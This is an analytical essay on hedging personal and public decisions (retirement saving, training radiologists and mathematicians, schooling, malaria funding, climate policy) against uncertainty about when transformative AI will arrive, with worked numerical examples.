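Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" because "it won't matter." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that he expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and robots to make goods and services so abundant that everyone can have whatever they want. Musk admitted that he is more optimistic than most people.

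The columnist Allison Schrager (2026) replies in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics, although she is optimistic about AI too and owns shares in an index fund partly for that reason.

A few people had stopped saving for some purposes before Musk spoke. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes the family of Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI. They weren't saving for college because they didn't expect their two children to go, and they spent some of the money on an extra holiday.

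There is little sign that many others have followed. American workers did cut their contributions to workplace retirement accounts in 2025, from an average of 9.2 percent of pay to 8.9 percent, but *Workers Cut Retirement Savings, Ask Employers for Help* (Mayer 2026) attributes this to financial pressure.

Fear of AI may have had some effect on saving. The share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5 to just over 10 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, according to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026). The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* found that these workers were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income, after adjusting for factors such as age and income. Economists would normally expect worried people to save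 more, but many of these workers may already have been short of money. The survey asked what people expected to do, which may differ from what they did.

The people planning to save less were afraid of AI, while those who expected it to make them more productive were less likely than others to plan to save less, so Musk's argument does not seem to explain any of this.

#### A worked example

Suppose a 35-year-old earns $80,000 a year after tax and can save $10,000 of it. Her savings grow by 4 percent a year after inflation. She retires at 65, spends the savings evenly over 25 years and also gets a public pension of $25,000. If she follows Musk's advice, she saves nothing for ten years and then starts.

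| Choice | AI transforms the economy in 2036 | AI doesn't arrive in her lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Saves from 35 | Spends $70,000 a year for ten years, then has $120,000 | Retires on $60,900 a year |
| Starts at 45 | Spends $80,000 a year for ten years, then has no savings | Retires on $44,100 a year |

A worker who misses the first third of her pension contributions has 47 percent less saved at 65, because those contributions would have had the longest time to grow. She then lives on 28 percent less for 25 years if transformative AI never comes. If she does save and AI comes early, she will have spent an eighth less for ten years.

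Economists often assume that a given percentage change in spending matters equally to rich and poor. On that assumption, and if savings become worthless once AI arrives, she should save when the chance that she will need the money in retirement is above about 17 percent. The threshold rises to about 34 percent if she discounts her future wellbeing by 2 percent a year.

Those thresholds are harder to meet than they look. AI that arrives in 2045 counts as late, but that is still eleven years before she retires. The chance that she retires without it is therefore lower than the 17 to 48 percent estimated earlier for arrival after 2040. Someone who shares Musk's confidence about the date, and also believes that savings will be worthless, could reasonably save less.

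The second belief is much more doubtful. If AI took her job and governments were slow to help, $120,000 at 45 would be very useful. Shares might also be worth far more. *AI's entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers' retirement plans* (Gioino, 2026) reports that AI is already producing large gains for people close to retirement. In the online discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, some people who expect transformative AI soon recommend saving more than usual, and one expects AI companies' shares to return a thousandfold. But AI companies' shares are a bet on early arrival, for savers as well as philanthropists, so a saver who wants a hedge also needs other investments.

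If she changes her mind and starts saving again at 45, she has to save about $18,800 a year to catch up by 65. If she pauses for only three years, she needs to save about $11,900 a year. A short pause is therefore fairly easy to make up for, but Musk's "10 or 20 years" is not. Saving also doesn't have to lock the money away, since some American retirement accounts, such as Roth IRAs, let people withdraw what they paid in without a penalty.

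### Whether robots can replace births and immigration

A similar argument is now common in debates about shrinking populations. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, suggested in 2024 that rich countries with falling populations and little immigration could do better than others because they would adopt robots and AI faster.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in 2017 that GDP per person had not grown more slowly in countries that had aged faster since 1990. Their later paper, *Demographics and Automation*, helps to explain why. Middle-aged workers do much of the manual work in factories, and ageing makes them scarce, so companies in ageing countries install more robots. But these industrial robots can't do care work such as washing and dressing frail people. The paper also found that in ageing countries, workers' share of income fell in the industries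 that were easiest to automate, which is bad for pension schemes that depend on wages.

The American trustees' figures allow a direct comparison of AI with births and immigration. Each row of the table changes one assumption in their main projection.

| Change | Effect on the balance over 25 years | Effect over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages grow 0.6 points a year faster | +0.71 | +1.15 |
| Women have 2.10 children on average instead of 1.75 | −0.02 | +0.75 |
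| 445,000 more immigrants a year | +0.23 | +0.42 |

(The effects are in percentage points of taxable wages.)

On these figures, raising wage growth by half a percentage point a year would help Social Security about as much over 75 years as an extra 0.4 children per woman, or 950,000 more immigrants a year. If AI raised wages, it could therefore make up for a large fall in births. The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026) reports that the trustees have cut their long-term forecast from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman. By their own rule of thumb, that adds about 0.33 percentage points to the shortfall. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* notes that the trustees also raised their forecasts of productivity and earnings growth over the next decade.

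The table also shows that births and immigration affect pension finances on different timescales. More births slightly worsen the scheme's finances for the first 25 years. In France, COR expects a higher birth rate to make no difference to pension costs as a share of GDP until the mid-2040s, and to lower them by 1 percentage point by 2070. Governments also have to pay for the children's schooling. As a way to fund pensions, encouraging births is therefore almost entirely a bet on AI arriving late. Immigrants usually arrive at working age and start paying tax soon afterwards, so immigration can pay off even if AI arrives in the 2030s.

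The governments with the most reason to rely on robots are also preparing for ageing populations in other ways. South Korea has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country and one of the world's lowest birth rates, yet in 2025 it passed a law to raise pension contributions in steps from 9 to 13 percent of earnings by 2033.

Japan has promoted robots in care homes for years, but in 2024 it more than doubled the ceiling on foreign workers under its main visa for jobs with labour shortages, to 820,000 over five years. That figure already allows for expected productivity gains. Japan also opened the visa to bus, taxi and lorry drivers, whose work self-driving vehicles are expected to do. Because the ceiling covers five years, Japan can lower the next one if the vehicles arrive by then.

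## Training professionals and educating children

Japan can change its visa ceiling every five years, but a country that trains its own specialists has to commit much further ahead. American radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, train for five or six years after medical school. If AI soon does their work better, they will have spent much of that time on a skill nobody needs.

### Hinton's advice on radiologists

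Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Ten years have now passed, and hospitals can't find enough radiologists.

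In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology jobs in the United States, a fifth of which had been open for more than sixty days. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Their caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI has made scans quicker and cheaper to produce.

Britain is short of radiologists too. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* estimates that the health service needs another 2,313 full-time consultants, 32 percent of the number required for safe care. The number of complex scans has grown by 5.9 percent a year since 2020, but the number of radiologists who read them has grown by only 3.9 percent a year.

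Gans, an economist who heard Hinton speak, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was partly right. In 2017 an AI model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. But most such tools look for one thing, and British consultant radiologists spend only about half their time reporting on scans. They also advise other doctors, plan treatment with them and teach. American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

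Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, AI measures kidneys instantly, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. The clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016.

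Elsewhere AI has saved less time. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use it, most often to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it for interpretation, 13 percent say it has reduced their workload, 15 percent say it has increased it, and the rest have noticed no change. One radiologist complained of having to check the AI's readings of stroke scans, often finding them wrong, and then explain this in the report.

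### If hospitals had stopped training

Suppose American hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2017 and admitted no radiology trainees for five years, until his first deadline passed. According to APDR, the American association of radiology programme directors, hospitals offered about 1,100 places a year in diagnostic radiology at the time, so about 5,500 fewer radiologists would have started work between 2022 and 2027. The country had 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, so the loss would equal about one in seven.

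Hospitals that resumed training in 2022 would have had no new radiologists until 2027 or 2028. If they had admitted a quarter more trainees than before, they would have needed another twenty years of intakes to replace the missing 5,500. Without the extra trainees, the shortage would have lasted for decades, because most of the missing radiologists would have worked into the 2050s.

Expanding training by a quarter would also have been difficult, because radiologists learn from other radiologists. British consultants already spend 23 percent of their time teaching and supervising, and 83 percent of radiology department directors worry that staff shortages are harming training. Stopping training would have freed some of that time, but less than the 23 percent figure suggests, because consultants do about three-quarters of this teaching while reporting on scans.

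A single country that stopped training radiologists, as Hinton advised, could have hired them from abroad. About 38 percent of Britain's consultant radiologists got their medical degrees overseas. But Hinton's advice was for everyone, and hiring from abroad only works if other countries keep training radiologists.

If Hinton had been right, those 5,500 people would each have wasted several years in training, but they would still have been qualified doctors and could have retrained in another specialty. Stopping was the riskier choice because hospitals could have cancelled training places at any time once AI was clearly replacing radiologists, but couldn't have produced experienced radiologists at short notice.

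### Whether medical students turned away

Some students did lose interest in radiology. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports a survey of 101 medical students in São Paulo, in which 11 of the 26 who had ever considered radiology had dropped the idea because of AI. In a Swiss survey, 26 percent of the students who didn't plan to become radiologists gave AI as one reason, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence-assisted medical imaging education*. Both surveys were small, and students may cite AI as a reason even if it didn't change their decision.

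In the United States, the number of applicants for radiology training has fallen by 15.5 percent since its peak in 2023, but APDR doesn't say why. Applications to all specialties have also fallen recently, by 6 percent in a year. Hospitals still filled 97.6 percent of their 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, RT Medical reports. In Britain, competition has grown from about four applicants per place in 2013 to eleven in 2025.

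Fear of AI has therefore reduced the number of radiologists in these two countries only slightly, because other applicants took nearly every training place. It would reduce numbers more in an occupation that already struggles to fill its courses.

Lack of money is a more immediate threat to training in Britain. The share of radiology departments with a recruitment freeze doubled to 38 percent in 2025, and English hospitals sometimes refuse training places because they have to pay half the cost. The Royal College of Radiologists says that 10 percent more places would save £100 million after ten years and close half of the shortfall. But that is only about 37 more trainees a year, and fewer than 200 would have qualified by then. Most of the improvement presumably comes from the calculation's assumption that productivity rises by 1.9 percent a year, so even the case for training more radiologists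 may depend on technology doing more of their work.

### Why 2026 may be different

The AI that Hinton had in mind could classify images. AI can now draft an interpretation of a scan, suggest a diagnosis, and do research-level mathematics. A radiologist who starts training in 2027 won't qualify until about 2033. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may be able to automate all white-collar work years before that.

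Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies doctors' labour markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are probably safe in the medium run as long as AI doesn't leap to artificial general intelligence. Radiology, though a reassuring example, is therefore weak evidence about what happens if it does. Radiologists have also questioned official projections of a shortage lasting until 2055, which leave out any effect of AI. The lead researcher called the criticism fair, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*.

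In September a senior radiologist argued online that hospitals should stop accepting trainees, because AI would outcompete them by the time they graduated and letting them start did them a disservice. *The Grouser in the Radiology Reading Room* (Postal, 2026) reports that most of the replies laughed this off, but he deserved a better answer. A health service that trains a thousand radiologists as a hedge can accept that the training may prove unnecessary, as a homeowner accepts paying for insurance. But each trainee has only one career, and loses years of it if AI comes early.

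Whoever wants to hedge against transformative AI arriving late has a good reason to pay for training. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), is starting an 18-month course for imaging technologists, who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, explains that UCSF pays $15,000 per trainee and subsidises wages so employees can train without leaving their jobs. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a region its size would normally have, and median pay is about $142,000.

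The value of a short course also depends less on when transformative AI arrives. Someone who starts this 18-month course now could be working by the middle of 2028. If AI took over the job in 2035, the technologist would have worked for more than six years, while the radiologist would have worked for about two years after six years of training.

### Young mathematicians

Early-career mathematicians may be the first researchers to reconsider their careers in large numbers because of AI. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. In the survey, 69.9 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

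The survey's organisers say it isn't rigorous. It spread through department mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Respondents who reported a lower chance of staying could also still be likely to stay. On the other hand, nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written papers on open problems.

Some respondents feared that universities would stop hiring. One imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI use and a $40,000 research post. Another would rather leave mathematics than do it mainly by directing AI, even if jobs were available. A third planned to carry on for now but be ready to change careers later.

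Training people only to prove theorems is a poor investment whether transformative AI arrives early or late, because the AI of 2026 can already prove difficult theorems and will still be available if transformative AI arrives late. Training radiologists is a better hedge against late arrival, because existing AI has not replaced them.

The case for training mathematicians now depends more on the work they do besides proving theorems. They teach engineers and scientists, and somebody has to understand and explain what AI has proved. Losing them would be hard to reverse, since a doctorate takes about five years and students need experienced supervisors. A university unsure about the future could admit fewer students instead of none and keep enough supervisors to expand again.

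It would also have to give those students work they can learn from. One respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed and that AI could now do. The respondent suggests giving students such projects anyway. Jones worries similarly that in hospitals, AI may leave an occupation intact but take over the routine tasks that beginners used to learn from.

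### General and narrow skills

A student can hedge by learning something useful in many occupations, though it may pay less than a specialty. Suppose two six-year courses start in 2027, and each costs the student 1 unit a year in fees and lost earnings. The narrow course then raises her income by 1 unit a year for thirty years, but the skill becomes worthless when AI arrives. The general course raises it by 0.6 units a year, and half of that gain continues after AI arrives.

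| Choice | Net gain if AI arrives in 2035 | Net gain if AI arrives in 2055 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow course | −4 | 16 |
| General course | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The narrow course beats not studying if the chance of the later date is above 20 percent, but it beats the general course only above 54 percent. The earlier estimates of a late arrival ran from 17 to 48 percent, so the general course is better than the narrow one throughout that range. But if only a fifth of the general course's value survives, the narrow course is better whenever the chance of the later date is above about 25 percent.

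A general skill is valuable because it lets someone change jobs, but AI may still be able to do it. A medical degree, for example, prepares someone for a wider range of jobs than expertise in reading one kind of scan. People often assume that reasoning and creativity are the skills most likely to survive. In 2024 THE Journal's *High School Math Students Worry About Future Jobs Due to Generative AI* reported that 48 percent of 825 pupils in a mathematics competition expected such skills to be more in demand than technical ones. Yet most research mathematicians surveyed are now less sure of their careers, though few people have more training in reasoning.

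Narrow skills can still matter while people are responsible for checking AI. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) argues that radiologists can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. That justifies teaching trainees to read scans unaided, at least until AI makes so few mistakes that human checking no longer helps.

### Schooling

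A child who started school at five this year will leave at eighteen in 2039. If schooling only raised wages, and those wages disappeared once transformative AI arrived, schooling would be almost purely a bet on AI arriving late.

Many of the benefits of schooling start at once. Schools look after children while their parents work, and give them friends, exercise and often a meal. A child who learns to read at six can enjoy books at seven. Reading and some knowledge of history and science would also help people to vote sensibly, look after their health and judge the answers they get from AI, even if nobody had to work. So schooling should keep more of its value after transformative AI arrives than a course that prepares people for a single job.

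A mistake here would also affect far more people than one in radiology. If a country expected early AI and let its schools decline for ten years, but AI came late, the children of that decade would enter adulthood with a worse education. Many of them would still be working in the 2080s. They could catch up as adults, and AI tutors might make that easier, but they would have to do it while earning a living and raising children.

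Some parents are already making smaller bets. Korinek's family stopped saving for college, but they could start again or borrow if their children decided to go. Taking a seven-year-old out of school would be much harder to undo.

Schools can also change what they teach without teaching less. AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026) reports that two educators and an AI expert, speaking at a meeting of American medical schools in November, urged the schools to change their teaching quickly and concentrate on doctors' human skills. For younger pupils, delaying specialisation may be enough. A sixteen-year-old who keeps up mathematics, writing and a science can still choose a narrow course at eighteen, with two more years of evidence about which courses AI has overtaken.

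## Malaria control

Money for malaria control can save lives next year or not until the 2040s, depending on what it buys. Two funders who agree about malaria may therefore spend differently if they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

Galvin's *Malaria deaths rose last year as funding cuts risk resurgence, WHO warns* (2025) reports that malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, 12,000 more than the year before. About 95 percent of the deaths were in Africa, and most were of children under five. UN News (2025) reports that spending on malaria in 2024 was $3.9 billion, 42 percent of the international target.

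### Bed nets

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, $276 million given jointly with GiveWell for insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where about one child in twelve dies before age five. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. The grant will buy 92 million nets, but only about 46 million of them are extra, at a cost of $6 per extra net, because the Global Fund, the largest donor to malaria control, would otherwise have bought some itself.

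The funders approved the grant in May 2026, and families will receive the nets between 2027 and 2029. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, more than 80 percent of babies sleep under a net just after a campaign, but this falls to about 50 percent after two years and about 20 percent after three. The grant will therefore save few lives after 2031.

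If AI transforms the world in 2028, bed nets already in use will keep working until something better is available. The money for the 2029 campaigns is more exposed to such a change because funders committed it three years ahead. They did so because earlier campaigns in the DRC ran late when the government didn't have enough money up front to plan a full round.

### Vaccines

Two malaria vaccines are in use, RTS,S and the newer and cheaper R21, and a child needs four doses of either. Researchers randomly chose 79 of 158 areas in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi to introduce RTS,S in 2019 while the rest waited (CIDRAP, *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids*). The vaccine prevented about one in eight deaths among eligible children over four years. Joi (2026) reports in *Major study confirms impact of the malaria vaccine* that only 71 percent of children had received three doses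 and 40 percent the fourth.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimated in 2024 that the R21 vaccine would save a life for about $4,200. It assumed that each dose cost $3.90 to buy and $2.75 to deliver, or $26.60 per child for four doses, and that vaccinating 100,000 children would prevent 629 deaths. UNICEF (2025) has since agreed a price of $2.99 a dose, due to take effect around the end of 2026. At that price, the same calculation gives about $3,650 per life saved, so vaccines and nets save lives at a similar cost.

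Most of the benefit comes within about four years of vaccination. RTS,S reduced malaria cases by 56 percent over the first year, but its efficacy had fallen to 36 percent by the fourth. In 2024 the Center for Global Development expected that vaccinating every child in malarial countries would take another decade. But governments and donors pay for each year's group of children separately and can stop or switch vaccines at any time, which makes the roll-out a series of short investments.

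For the same reason, the think tank sees little option value in waiting for a better vaccine. A vaccine that attacks the parasite at several stages of its life won't reach final trials before 2030, which is too late for a child born in 2027. This is also a good reason not to wait for AI to design a vaccine, unless AI can also shorten the trials, approval and manufacturing to a year or two.

### Clinics and factories

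In September 2024 researchers from the Center for Global Development visited Kisantu, the district where the DRC planned to start using R21 about two weeks later. The doses had been in the country since June, but none had reached the provinces, and clinic staff had heard nothing about the vaccine.

Some of these problems are quick to fix. The researchers thought that up to $500 million for delivering doses that donors had already bought could have an extremely high return. Building a health system that can also deliver the next invention takes much longer, because it requires trained staff, refrigerated storage and a government that can keep paying for them. Nigeria has a health budget of about $10 per person a year. Most African Union countries still miss their own spending target for health, according to *Who will pay for the malaria vaccines in Africa?*

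Local manufacturing is slower still. After rich countries hoarded vaccines during the Covid pandemic, Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, offered African manufacturers $1 billion in subsidies. Arab News' *Children's lives at risk from US funding cuts to vaccine alliance* reports that eighteen months later none had been able to claim any of it, because they first needed money to build laboratories and production lines. A manufacturer that raised the money in 2027 might supply vaccines from the early 2030s and continue for decades.

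If AI arrived early, clinics would still be useful, because a nurse with a working refrigerator can deliver an AI-designed vaccine as easily as R21. A vaccine factory in Senegal would have to compete with automated plants abroad, and might be useful mainly as insurance against more vaccine hoarding.

### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change that mosquitoes pass on to more of their offspring than usual, so it spreads through a whole population. Researchers want to use gene drives to make malaria mosquitoes scarce or to stop them carrying the parasite. A successful gene drive would maintain itself, whereas nets and vaccines need new money every year.

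Nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild. Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026) says the consortium hopes to run field trials by 2030. Politics may prevent that. In August 2025 Burkina Faso suspended the consortium's work after a release of modified mosquitoes, even though the consortium had the required approvals and the mosquitoes didn't contain a gene drive. Think Global Health adds that no releases are planned in Uganda, the other country where the consortium had been preparing to test its mosquitoes.

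Another project, Transmission Zero, aims to limit risk by testing in stages. Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes two strains, one that blocks the parasite and one that carries the gene drive. The team will first test the parasite-blocking strain alone, possibly from 2027. If something goes wrong, those mosquitoes will die out. The team will add the gene drive only if the first strain proves safe and effective.

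Gene drives could bring very large benefits. *The potential of gene drives in malaria vector species to control malaria* simulates releases in sixteen areas of West Africa. The number of mosquitoes falls by 72 to 98 percent on average, depending on the area, and adding gene drives to vaccines and improved nets averts at least 60 percent more cases. These results come from a model. Several mosquito species also spread malaria in Africa, so a drive that works in one species might achieve little where others do most of the biting.

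Gene drives are unlikely to save many lives before the late 2030s, even if trials start on time. The malaria vaccine RTS,S had its first successful trials in human volunteers in 1997, but the World Health Organization didn't endorse it until 2021. AI could speed up the laboratory work on gene drives, but researchers would still have to observe mosquitoes over several seasons and persuade governments to allow the release of mosquitoes that may cross borders.

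### How much of the benefit survives

About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

If AI progress were rapid, a programme that prevents a fixed share of deaths would therefore save about 30 percent as many lives in 2050 as it would otherwise (500,000 ÷ 1,650,000). That suggests a retained value (r) of about 0.3. The table applies this value to all four investments and uses the invented arrival dates from the first worked example, which give transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2030, 30 percent in 2040 and 20 percent in 2060. The dates for clinics, factories and gene drives are guesses, and the table spreads the benefits evenly over each period.

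| Investment | Money spent | Deaths averted | Expected value kept if r = 0.3 | If r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 2026–2029 | 2027–2031 | 86% | 80% |
| Vaccine roll-out | 2027–2030 | 2027–2034 | 78% | 69% |
| Clinics and factories | 2027–2031 | 2032–2051 | 52% | 32% |
| Gene drives | 2027–2039 | 2040–2059 | 44% | 20% |

If AI made all malaria work worthless as soon as it arrived, nets would keep four-fifths of their expected value and gene drives only one-fifth. A funder can therefore support nets without a firm view of when AI will arrive, but the case for gene drives depends heavily on AI arriving late or on malaria persisting after AI arrives.

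The figure of 0.3 is crude, partly because it combines three diseases and AI might help more with some than others. Malaria now causes about a quarter of the combined deaths. If that share stayed the same under slow progress but rose to half under rapid progress, r for malaria alone would be about 0.6. Dividing one median by another also hides a lot of disagreement, and superforecasters expected a smaller gap between the two cases than the experts did.

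The forecasts also distinguish between levels of AI progress only up to 2030. If progress is slow until then, AI could still transform medicine in the 2040s, and the forecast of 1.65 million deaths presumably allows for that. Without transformative AI, there might be more deaths in 2050, which would make the true r lower.

However, 0.3 is much too low for nets, because it is a figure for 2050 and malaria deaths wouldn't fall by 70 percent in the year AI arrived. If they fell steadily over twenty years, the nets in the table would lose less than 1 percent of their expected value.

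Clinics probably deserve a higher r too. Many of the forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce deaths in the near term, because most deaths from these diseases occur where people are poor and health systems are weak. Good drugs already exist for all three. Artemisinin, now a standard malaria drug, took almost a decade to leave China after its discovery there, and another twenty years to become widely available. If AI produces better drugs quickly, a shortage of clinics will matter more, and if it doesn't, the same clinics can deliver the R21 malaria vaccine.

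With an r of 0.8, spending on clinics would keep 86 percent of its expected value, the same share that nets keep with an r of 0.3. Several forecasters expected AI to reduce deaths by reducing poverty, which would also help governments pay for clinics. The main exception is a cure that needs hardly any delivery, such as a working gene drive.

Gene-drive research may still be worth funding because it is cheap. Transmission Zero's $15 million would avert about 3,600 deaths if spent on nets. If a working gene drive would prevent 100,000 deaths a year for twenty years, counting only 44 percent of them leaves 880,000. The $15 million would then do as much good as nets if it raised the chance of success by about 0.4 percentage points. Getting a gene drive into use would cost far more than one grant. If the whole effort cost $500 million, it would need about a 14 percent chance of success to match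 nets, and it is much less certain that it has one.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Malaria deaths rose in 2024, before the largest cuts in aid. In 2025 the United States withdrew $1.58 billion of support from Gavi, and other donors reduced theirs, leaving Gavi $1.9 billion short of the $11.9 billion it wanted for 2026 to 2030. Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said its malaria programme had been cut the most. Gavi also lowered its 2030 target for vaccine coverage from 85 to 70 percent, and she expects tens of thousands more children to die as a result.

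African governments now have to choose between vaccines within fixed budgets. Gavi estimates that funding gaps will mean 600,000 fewer lives saved by 2030 across all its vaccines, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Progress against malaria, cervical cancer at risk due to funding constraints*. Target Malaria cites a projection that a 30 percent cut in malaria funding would lead to 640 million fewer nets and nearly 400,000 more deaths.

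These cuts strengthen the case for buying nets and vaccines now, because they leave good opportunities unfunded. Before the new grant, the DRC didn't have enough money for nets everywhere, partly because the Global Fund limits how much of its malaria funding one country can receive. Without the grant, ten of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for nets in 2027–2029, according to Coefficient Giving. GiveWell estimated that about sixteen would have had no net campaign.

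Existing tools can still achieve a lot. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that malaria deaths there fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025. Thabani Maphosa of Gavi told allAfrica (2026) that the country had combined vaccines with nets, preventive drugs and community work. Weather or changes in reporting could explain part of a one-year fall, but Burkina Faso, which suspended gene-drive research, made this progress without gene drives.

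Still, a funder who moved all their money into nets would depend on tools that may become less effective. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides and parasites to drugs, which matters most if AI comes late and the world still needs those tools in 2045. This is a reason to keep funding some gene-drive research, especially while it needs only small grants.

Funding delivery teams is more urgent than funding new factories, because the teams break up when funding stops, whereas companies can build a vaccine factory later. If donors let Gavi redirect the $1 billion that manufacturers haven't been able to claim, that money would cover about half of Gavi's shortfall.

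## Cutting carbon emissions

If donors decide against a vaccine factory now, companies can still build one in 2035, and the main loss is a few years of vaccines. Postponing emissions cuts does more lasting harm, because much of the carbon dioxide that countries emit in the meantime will stay in the air for centuries. Some people with a lot of influence over AI or energy policy nonetheless expect AI to solve the problem.

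### The bet on AI

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known version of this bet in early October 2024. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, quotes him as saying that the world will miss its climate goals anyway and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." Invezz's *Former Google CEO prioritises AI investments over climate goals* (2024) adds that he thought the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 was too ambitious.

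Schmidt has a point about whether to limit AI because of its energy use, a narrower question than whether to tax carbon or build wind farms, though Marcus points out that he has a large stake in AI companies. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) put the emissions of AI computing at about 220 million tonnes around 2020. The Global Carbon Project, in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), expects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year, about 200 times as much. AI's emissions have grown since 2020, but shutting AI down would still leave nearly all of the problem.

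In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told the *New York Times* that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that anyone who wanted to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI." Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) notes that he didn't know which energy source would do it. Other AI executives have been more specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered about a perfect battery, and Dario Amodei hopes for carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat.

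The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the BBC that with the help of AI, researchers would learn to harness nuclear fusion within five years, and that fusion would supply electricity grids in eight to fifteen years (Rowlatt, *US energy chief tells BBC nuclear fusion will soon power the world*). He repeated the eight-to-fifteen-year forecast in Bloomberg's *Fusion Power Possible in Eight Years, US Energy Chief Says* (2025). A month later, his department published a plan to have commercial fusion power by the mid-2030s, according to ExchangeMonitor's *EnergySec Wright lays out roadmap for fusion* (2025).

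Wright also defended cutting billions of dollars in renewable energy subsidies, partly because of AI and partly because he thinks wind and solar power have had subsidies for long enough. But a government that cuts support for existing clean energy while promising fusion by 2040 is making much the same bet as Huang.

### What ten more years of emissions would do

Warming depends mostly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Ten years at about 40 billion tonnes a year therefore adds

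400 / 1,000 × 0.45°C = 0.18°C

A ten-year delay adds 0.18°C of warming (likely range 0.11 to 0.25°C), even though emissions can only be cut gradually. Suppose countries cut emissions from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero in a straight line over thirty years. They would emit 600 billion tonnes during the cuts whenever they started, so waiting ten years at the current rate would add 400 billion tonnes.

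By the same arithmetic, if emissions stay at today's level until Wright's first fusion plant supplies a grid, the world will warm by another 0.14 to 0.27°C before then.

These numbers are small, but damage grows faster than temperature. In DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, damage rises with the square of warming and reaches 3.12 percent of world output at 3°C. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations report that warming could reach 2.8°C by the end of this century. Under DICE's assumptions, a further 0.18°C would cost about 0.36 percent of world output every year.

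Delay also lets people build more things that burn fossil fuels. The IPCC estimated in 2022 that existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit 660 billion tonnes of CO2 over the rest of their lives if their owners ran them as usual. Adding the fossil-fuel power stations then planned brought the total to 850 billion tonnes, enough to cause about 0.38°C of warming. A coal plant that opens in 2030 could still be running in 2070, and a badly insulated building can last even longer.

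If AI provides cheap clean power in the meantime, owners could close their plants early. But the new power would have to cost less than the fuel and upkeep of an existing plant, which is harder than beating the full cost of a new plant, including construction.

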